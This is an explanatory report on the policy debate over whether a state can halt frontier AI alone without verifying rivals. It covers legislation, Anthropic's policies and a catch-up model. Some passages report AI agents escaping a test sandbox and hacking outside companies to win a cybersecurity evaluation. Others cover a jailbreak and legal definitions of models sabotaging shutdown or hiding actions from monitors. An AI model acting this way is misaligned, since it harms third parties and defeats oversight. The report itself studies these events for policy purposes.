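# Can a country justify halting frontier AI alone when it cannot verify what its rivals are doing?

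## What is a unilateral halt on frontier AI, and why is it said to need verified restraint abroad?

A unilateral halt on frontier AI is a binding order by one government that stops the use or development of the most capable AI models on its own territory, without any agreement that obliges rival states to do the same. The idea became a political issue in the United States in 2026, when leaders and employees of the big AI companies began asking for ways to slow their field down, and opponents answered that China would carry on regardless. That answer relies on a general claim, the verifiability standard, which holds that a government is justified in halting its own frontier models only if it can verify that its rivals have halted theirs. Critics reply that this standard would forbid every halt, however dangerous the models had become. Most of the dispute concerns the United States and China,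 but the same reasoning would apply to any two states with a gap in AI capability.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The American think tank Third Way counted seven such models in its guide to the subject, and warned that the list changes constantly as developers train new ones. It accepts training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, as a workable way to identify frontier models, but wants legal definitions to be based on capability. A halt defined by a fixed amount of compute could miss a model that reached the frontier with less.

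The leader is the state with the most capable models, and the follower is the rival behind it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two such states, measures the gap between them in time. The lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. The two can differ because some of the follower's progress is diffusion, which means it comes from the leader's ideas, publications, products or stolen work. If the leader stops producing anything new, the follower has less left to learn or copy as it catches up.

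### What a halt can stop

A government can stop four different activities. It can stop deployment, which means supplying a model to customers. It can stop internal use, in which the developer's own staff and automated systems work with a model that outsiders may never see. It can stop training, the long computation that produces a model. Or it can stop research into better methods, some of which runs on a much smaller scale than training a flagship model.

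A halt on deployment would not cover the tests a developer runs on its own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The test was one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so a ban on deployment would not have applied to the agents. Such incidents add to the broader fear of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop or correct it.

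Internal use also affects how fast the next model arrives. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, the company reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. A developer under a deployment halt could keep using its model in this way, and might even have more chips for the purpose. In Gan's model a developer divides its computing capacity into a share for serving customers (i), a share for research into stronger models (x) and a share for safety research (s), with i + x + s = 1. A deployment halt pushes i towards zero. Unless the order also limits x, the freed chips can go there. (Lost revenue pulls the other way, since somebody has to pay for the chips.)

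Gan also distinguishes the danger of using a model of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A training halt removes only the second danger. Many campaigners for a "pause" have roughly this kind of halt in mind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue between a supporter and an opponent, the supporter explains that existing chatbots would keep running and only the training of new models would slow.

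Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. Smaller-scale internal research continued, which will recover part of the lost time. Because the delay was voluntary, it does not meet the definition of a halt, which requires a government order.

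### A rival who continues and a rival nobody can see

Verification means establishing, usually with the other side's cooperation, that it is keeping to a limit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, describes the purpose of verification as giving countries that share safety commitments more confidence that the others are upholding them. Detection requires only learning, from any source including intelligence, that a rival is advancing.

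A state that relies on detection learns little from seeing no sign of a foreign training run, because the run may be well hidden. With inspectors in the data centres, it can verify that no run is going on there, though it may still worry about data centres it has never heard of. Anthropic calls detectability a lower standard than verifiability, but thinks even detectability is unusually hard to achieve for AI, because a training run is much easier to conceal than a missile silo and its inputs have many ordinary uses.

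The objection that "we can't stop, because we can't verify what China is doing" could refer to either of two situations, which people in this debate tend to conflate.

In one case, the rival is known to be continuing. Its laboratories release new models, and its officials or advisers say openly that they will not slow down. Inspectors could only confirm what everyone already knows, so the decision to halt does not depend on verification. It depends on how far the halted country would fall behind and whether the halt is worth that loss.

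In the other case, the government doesn't know whether its rival is continuing. The rival has either gone quiet or announced a halt that may be false. Verification could then settle whether to halt, because a government that would gladly stop if its rival had really stopped might refuse if the rival were secretly continuing.

The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue keeps trying to distinguish the worry that China would refuse to agree to a pause from the worry that it would agree and then defect in secret. The opponent only repeats that China will race ahead. The dialogue is a caricature, but the confusion is real, and the two worries require different responses. A refusal calls for an estimate of lost ground or for better diplomacy, while secret defection calls for inspectors.

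At the end of 2026, the United States looks closer to the situation in which its rival openly continues. Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, rejected American calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, saying "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the South China Morning Post). Gao is an adviser and was not announcing state policy. He was also responding to proposals from American companies, and nobody knows how Beijing would respond to an actual American halt. It might feel less need to hurry, or it might see a chance to pull ahead.

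### The argument in five steps

Opponents of halting alone rarely set out the whole case in one place. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. If a country halts its frontier models, its rivals will continue to develop theirs, or may continue.
2. The halt then lets them catch up and, in time, move ahead.
3. A less careful or hostile rival in front is worse than the risk that the halt removes.
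4. Only verified restraint abroad prevents this outcome.
5. So no country should halt its frontier models without verification.

The opening premise includes the words "or may continue", and the argument changes depending on whether rivals will continue or only may. If they certainly will, the argument concerns lost ground, and verification is irrelevant. If they only may, the harm in premise 3 has to be weighed by its probability, and a small chance of a bad outcome does not by itself outweigh a large and present danger at home. To rule out a unilateral halt altogether in that case, an opponent needs either a high probability or a rule against running the risk at all. How likely rivals are to continue, and how soon anyone would notice, depends on what outsiders can detect or verify of their work. The record of states that stopped weapons programmes without being able to check on their rivals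 is also relevant.

A follower that relies on diffusion from the leader slows down when the leader stops. Gan therefore finds that a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead suggests, though not indefinitely. The claim that rivals would catch up has to specify the length of the halt, and testing it means asking how long the halted country would stay ahead. A two-week halt on deployment would give a rival very little, but a five-year halt on research might give away the whole lead.

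Premise 3 compares two dangers, and it covers several different fears. One is that a hostile government would turn superior models against the country that halted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of authoritarian governments with "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US", in a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes. Another is that a careless developer in the lead would lose control of its systems, which would hurt everyone. A third is that a rival could catch up enough, even without overtaking, to leave the leader less room to slow down later, when the models are more dangerous and caution matters more. On that view, an early halt uses up the lead too soon.

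Some of these fears could be justified even if others are not. If the chief danger is loss of control, how careful a laboratory is matters more than which country it is in, and a halt that stops one reckless developer may reduce the danger even though another remains. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stopped. Calling it that assumes premise 3. If racing together is dangerous enough, a country may do better by stopping alone, and then the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. So the premise depends on when halting lowers the risk even though a rival continues. A separate moral question is whether a government can justify building something dangerous by arguing that somebody else would have built it anyway.

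The word "only" in premise 4 excludes some obvious alternatives, and the premise fails if any kind of halt can be justified without verification. A country with a long lead might halt for less time than its rivals need to catch up. A country with good intelligence might halt, watch, and start again when it sees a rival advancing, provided it still has a response window, meaning time to restart before the lead is gone. Verification may not be enough either. Gan observes that even a mutual pause meets the objection only if each side still has time to respond when it discovers that the other has cheated, and an inspector's report is of little use after the response window has closed.

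The conclusion covers all four kinds of halt without distinguishing between them. One objection is that it rules out every unilateral halt in principle, since a rival that accepts verified limits has in effect joined an agreement, and the halt is then hardly unilateral. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with any power a government has, or might acquire, to stop dangerous models regardless of what other countries do.

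### Who holds which position

Anthropic comes close to adopting the verifiability standard as a rule for itself. It wrote in its June essay that the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development would be good for the world, and that it expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In its view, a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others have stopped. It also requires agreed terms on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. One laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic writes that this "accomplishes much less" because it changes who is in front without starting the wider deliberation it wants.

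"Much less" is a weaker claim than "nothing" or "harm". Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic does say that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply lets the least cautious developers catch up.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, originally obliged the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy set capability levels with required safeguards for each, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment, although GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

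The reason Anthropic gave in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead".

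It would be easy to read this as proof that even the most safety-minded company considers stopping alone pointless. The appendix on competitors complicates the reading. There Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment for as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is a promise to stop alone, and it does not depend on anyone else's restraint. What it requires is evidence about how far behind the others are, which is a matter of detection. So the policy and the essay apply different tests, one about distance and the other about verified restraint, and a government could adopt the former without the latter. (Anthropic has revised the policy since. The contents page of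 version 3.1, the April edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still lists the appendix.)

Employees of several companies took up the theme in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text. The signatories write that each company "and country" is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They are describing incentives, and do not ask for a slowdown now or claim that a country would be wrong to halt alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, goes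 a little further, commenting that survival depends on coordination because no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. His claim is also about what actors are willing to do, and does not settle whether one of them should stop alone.

President Trump refuses any slowdown. In September he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 29 September he said that the country was leading China and everyone else, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place (Mint, *Trump’s AI game plan*). His position differs from the verifiability standard, whose supporters would halt once inspectors were in place. Trump wants to stay ahead and expects the winner to take everything, so even a verified pause that froze the American lead might not satisfy him.

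Other opponents distrust a verified treaty as much as a unilateral halt. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, bases its case on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, noting that five countries had the bomb when the treaty came into being and four more have acquired it since. It doubts that a treaty could restrain AI either, and ends with the maxim that unilateral disarmament does not work. Anyone who accepts both points has no use for a verifiability standard, because no verification would be good enough to meet it.

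People dispute whether anyone proposes a unilateral halt. Astral Codex Ten has its supporter insist that almost nobody wants one, and cites the campaign group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, all of whom ask for an international pause. PauseAI says it is "primarily" asking for a treaty, which leaves room for other demands. Some campaigners think that even a unilateral pause would make the world safer than no pause, because rivals would lose the American research they now imitate. They still prefer a treaty, but don't think a halt has to wait for one. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Free Beacon's main target, has demanded that three American companies pause and backs a bill against building more AI computing power in the United States. Both positions are closer to acting alone than PauseAI's proposed treaty is.

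A few analysts reach a similar conclusion by considering the size of the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, so the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that such a rule would ever permit a slowdown. She asked people in Washington how large a lead was enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Their policies suggest to her that the real answer is "the larger, the better".

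Suspicion runs in both directions between the United States and China. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein thinks Beijing is unlikely to join a pause and that its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage. Krueger, however, says China has shown more interest than America in slowing down and regulating. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market flotation, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June essay. Chinese officials have about as much reason to wonder whether an American call for restraint serves American interests as American officials have to wonder the same about a Chinese one. This is a reason for verification on both sides, and it gives neither side a special claim to good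 faith.

### From one company to a whole country

Much of the evidence that no one can stop alone without unacceptable losses comes from companies' statements about themselves, and it does not apply to states in the same way. A company that stops while its domestic competitors continue can lose its place quickly, because they work at a similar level. A state can bind all its companies at once. If the United States halted training nationwide, no American laboratory would lose ground to another, and the nearest rival still training would be foreign and further behind. Anthropic has remarked that a pause by one laboratory would change who the front-runner is. Under a national halt, that would happen only after the foreign rival had used up the whole catch-up time. A national halt also cuts off more diffusion than a company's pause can, since a follower loses little when one American laboratory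 stops publishing and the others continue.

The Responsible Scaling Policy's point about safety research also applies differently to a government. A company that falls behind may lose the advanced models it needs for that research and the income that pays for it. A government that orders a halt can exempt safety work on existing models and, if necessary, fund that work from taxes.

Companies face a legal obstacle that states do not. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the longer Chinese edition of its article, explains that competitors who agreed to slow down together might count as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A pause set by law avoids this problem, and Amodei argues that only law can ensure that everyone complies. While the companies are asking the government to coordinate a slowdown, the White House has left the decision to each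 company. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has argued that companies can slow down by themselves when they think their models are unsafe, according to CoinGape's *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands*.

In one respect, though, the argument against stopping alone is stronger for a state than for a company. A state that stops alone may be risking its security, while a company risks its market. A company can also ask its government to impose the same rule on its competitors, but no higher authority could impose it on a state's rivals.

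## What powers to stop a frontier model exist or are proposed, and do they depend on what rivals do?

The clearest example of a government stopping a frontier model is the US Department of Commerce's order of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The department relied on export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Congress had passed no law specifically for stopping dangerous models, but several pending bills would create one.

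### The directive of June 2026

Mythos 5 worried officials because of its skill at hacking. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 meant for the general public, with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The letter required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

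Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The warning seems to have come from Amazon. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken his concerns to the White House.

The directive did not order a general shutdown, as the civil-society project CADE noted in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But to comply fully without one, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality. It could not reliably apply a restriction based on nationality in real time, according to *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*, published by VPNCentral, a minor trade site. Anthropic itself said only that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of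 complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they now need controls on users' nationality. If developers build these controls, a similar order could stop foreign use without a general shutdown.

So an order about foreigners halted deployment for everyone. It also restricted internal use, because Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access to the models. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought that applying the same rule to every laboratory could make frontier development unprofitable and perhaps illegal, because so many foreigners work on these models. The government never applied the rule that widely, and it did not order anyone to stop training.

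Anthropic complied under protest. It had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak, which found a few minor, known software flaws, and it argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It added that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new deployments in the industry. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wants a statutory process "grounded in technical facts" and objected that it had received only verbal evidence. This is Anthropic's account, and the government's letter gave no reasons to compare it with.

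On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American companies and agencies, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the directive altogether, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day, ending a deployment halt that had lasted less than three weeks.

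Albergotti warned within hours of the order that it could hurt the United States in its technology race with China, but published accounts of the episode contain no measured gain by a Chinese developer. Such a gain was unlikely because the order took only two models off the market and left Anthropic's other models and all its competitors' products available. Allies had more reason to complain, since the EU had spent weeks negotiating an offer of access to Mythos and lost it within days of securing it. If China gained anything, it was probably goodwill among foreign customers who now had a reason to distrust American suppliers. Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer Chinese open-source models.

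No published account suggests that officials first checked whether Chinese laboratories had stopped anything. Foreign rivals did matter to the decision, but in the opposite way from the one the verifiability standard assumes. The directive was aimed at foreign access, and Chatham House lists anxiety about China's access to the most advanced capabilities among the motives of American policy. On that reasoning, the existence of a rival was a ground for withdrawing a model. (It was not applied with much consistency. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling", because the same administration was willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.)

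### What the American proposals would allow

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had caused the Hugging Face breach, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's record of the bill lists five more sponsors from both parties. Anthropic had published its own Advanced AI Framework in June. By October it was quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill based on the framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks,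 and pause advanced development in the meantime.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Trigger | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operation of, and access to, models offered to outsiders | A serious incident that has already happened, outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, deployment or internal use | An imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Hearing in the department, then federal courts |
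| Anthropic's framework | Deployment | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or an evaluation that finds a significant catastrophic risk | An agency, or a court at its request | Fast-track judicial review |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use | An imminent risk of mass casualties or huge damage, from one of three causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge rules before the order takes effect |
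| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training, modification and new releases | The law's entry into force | Congress, then a new federal department | No special procedure in the official summary |

The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order any proportionate response to a "covered incident", from suspending particular accounts to stopping inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The Secretary would first have to determine that such an incident had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, a model concealing its capabilities or actions from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. They also include a wider category of loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

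The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no expiry date for an order. A developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

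The bill allows an order only after an incident, so a credible warning of one is not enough. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act earlier, as soon as a catastrophic risk was "present or impending". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise in one of a few specified ways, such as help with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon, an autonomous cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

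The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a provisional order, then a final one. The provisional order would rest on a preliminary judgment and last at most 45 days. The Secretary would normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could act without warning if the danger was too close. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. After the hearing, or if nobody asked for one, the Secretary could issue a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew it only after a new finding that the danger was still imminent. Courts could set aside a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, but could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

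The same bill would largely prevent a repeat of June. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure, and any other order on that ground would be unenforceable. The government might still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as the ordinary protection of American technology.

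Anthropic's framework restricts the government more. Anthropic (2026) presents it as a set of options, one of which would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could act if a developer had skipped a required report, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, lacked time or access, or had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, forbid further deployments until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on sale, but none of these remedies would stop training.

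The October draft requires going to court, which was only one of the options in the framework. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to shut a model down, even after finding an imminent risk. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the draft because the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The draft is narrower than that act in other ways, because it requires a judge and covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called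 the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The Sanders and Casar plan would apply even if no model had proved dangerous. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, which would ban training, modifying or fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) any system above 10²⁵ computing operations. It would also ban releasing any such system not yet on the market. Both bans would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, so the length of the training halt would depend on how quickly an administration staffed a department it might not want. Systems already on sale could apparently remain on sale. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

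### Stopping a released model and stopping one in development

These proposals differ most in whether they apply before a model is released. The Kill Switch Act covers only developers that offer the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults.

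Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in light of the Hugging Face breach, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The power it would create, however, would probably not have applied to that breach. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. The bill would not have covered the pre-release model, which was not yet offered to third parties. GPT-5.6 Sol might have qualified because it was being offered to a small group of trusted partners around that time, but the incident began in a structured test. A government lawyer could reply that the incident was no longer red-teaming once the agents were inside another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.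 Even if a court accepted this argument, the Secretary would have power over only the weaker model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend internal use and development, so the power would cover a model still being tested. It is less clear whether the Secretary could stop a training run, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could argue that a new run still short of that figure has not yet produced a frontier model, and that the Secretary must wait. The threshold also excludes most small-scale research into better methods. Unless the order specified otherwise, it would extend to modified versions of the model and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, which would limit a developer's ability to simply start again.

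A deployment halt under any of these powers would leave a developer free to train the next model. Chatham House makes the same criticism of American policy in June, arguing that restricting models just before release does nothing to slow frontier development. This is reassuring for someone worried about foreign competition, but it leaves someone worried about loss of control inside a laboratory without the power they most want.

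### Where rivals appear in the texts

None of the published texts makes an order depend on what foreign developers are doing, and press accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no such condition. The FRONTIER Act uses "verification" throughout to refer to private organisations that would inspect American developers. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary, when writing the shutdown rules, to weigh the danger that shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it does not list American competitiveness among the factors to consider.

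What rivals do could indirectly affect a decision to stop a model in a few ways. For example, the Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The bill gives no reason for this, but the Director is the official most likely to know how far ahead or behind a rival is.

Under the FRONTIER Act, private inspectors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A developer could try to count "staying ahead of China" among those benefits, and an inspector that agreed might never refer the model to the Secretary. But the Secretary can act without a referral. The test for an emergency order is an imminent catastrophic risk, and it does not mention benefits. The Secretary must withdraw the order when the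 danger has passed, and a foreign breakthrough would not by itself meet that condition.

Anthropic's framework would partly exclude such considerations by forbidding an agency to favour or penalise a developer on grounds unrelated to a model's evaluations or dangerous capabilities. That rule is mainly about treating companies equally, and may not prevent a government from being lenient with all of them because of China. Still, it contrasts sharply with Anthropic's essay of the same month, which makes a general slowdown depend on verified restraint by other developers. The company seems to think that blocking one unsafe release, unlike pausing the whole frontier, needs no assurance from abroad.

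Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies, and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The pause would start without waiting for any of this, and the government would work on the problem of foreign developers while the pause was in effect. When the pause ended would depend on a federal department.

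The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act probably left rivals out of it because they do not regard it as a way to slow AI down. When Moran introduced it, he said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". In his view, an emergency stop is an ordinary safety device, and a country can have one and still compete to develop AI.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission a standing power to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also evaluate a model for "systemic risk", which includes serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, and demand measures to reduce any it finds. Before making a demand, it may open a dialogue with the developer and accept binding commitments instead. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine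 a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

The Act does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission can halt deployment but not training. This power does not depend on what the EU's rivals do. American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe are subject to the same rules as European ones, so the Commission can stop all of them from selling the same kind of product there. Neither a European nor an American order could take a Chinese model off the Chinese market.

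Such an order may not require a law written for AI. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks.

China's main instrument is a set of interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it commits a serious violation or refuses to correct a violation. The grounds for suspension include illegal content and breaches of data and security law, but nothing about foreign developers. As in Europe, the measures do not apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A provider can in principle appeal to a higher authority or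 sue, though Chinese courts are less independent of the government than American or European ones.

Beijing may well be able to stop a training run, because the state can tell a laboratory what it wants in ways that no published regulation describes. Chinese authorities have often acted against technology companies at short notice. In November 2020, for example, they blocked the stock market flotation of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. So neither the United States nor China can tell from the other's laws whether it would halt, and Beijing has little reason to be reassured by a bill in Congress.

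### A political test

Because the triggers are domestic, the verifiability standard has no legal force under any of these powers. A Commerce Secretary acting under the FRONTIER Act could lawfully stop a model the day after a Chinese laboratory released a stronger one. The developer might argue in court that the Secretary had ignored China. American courts sometimes strike down a decision because an agency overlooked an important aspect of a problem, but the developer would have to explain why China's progress was relevant to whether its own model was about to cause a catastrophe.

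The Secretary could also lawfully do nothing. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch Acts provide that the official "may" issue an order, and American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act. A government that accepted the verifiability standard could therefore hold either power for years without using it, or let a 90-day order lapse because a rival was catching up. Politicians apply the standard when they decide whether to pass such a law and whether to use it, and it may matter more in those decisions than anything in the law's text.

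At the start of December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the American proposals. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants shutdown powers passed in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January must start again. Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill went to committee after they were introduced in September. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) had heard in September that only a different bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, stood a chance before 2027.

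The new Congress will be friendlier to such laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the November elections the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), thinks that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump opposes any slowdown, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. Until his term ends in January 2029, a new power to halt frontier models would therefore need either his signature or many Republican votes. The Secretary who decided whether to use that power would also be his appointee.

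## How long would a country that halts stay ahead of one that continues?

Under Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, the United States could stop for six months if China is six months behind. It could stop for longer than that without falling behind, because part of China's progress is diffusion from the leader, which shrinks once the leader stops. How much longer depends on how much of China's progress is diffusion, which nobody has measured directly.

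### A follower that learns from the leader

In Gan's model, the follower does its own research at speed a and each month also closes a fixed share d of the gap G between itself and the leader, so its total speed is a + dG. The halt ends all work on stronger AI models, which in practice means stopping both training and research.

When the leader stops, the gap closes quickly at first and then more slowly, because diffusion is a share of a gap that keeps shrinking. Near the end the follower is working almost alone. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, or dG/a. Gan shows that the follower draws level after

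T = ln(1 + u) / d

months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a follower is six months behind and keeping pace, with u = 3.9. For every point of progress it makes by its own research, it gets 3.9 points from the leader. If its own research yields one point a month, it moves at 4.9 points a month, and the leader's six-month lead is a gap of 6 × 4.9 = 29.4 points. Diffusion supplies 3.9 points a month at that gap, so d is 3.9 / 29.4, or about 0.13. If the leader halts, it stays ahead for ln(4.9) / d = 1.59 / 0.13, or about 12 months.

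In this example, a six-month lead lasts a year. Six months into the halt, the follower has covered about 20 of the 29.4 points, but it has slowed from 4.9 points a month to 2.2. The last 9 points take it another six months.

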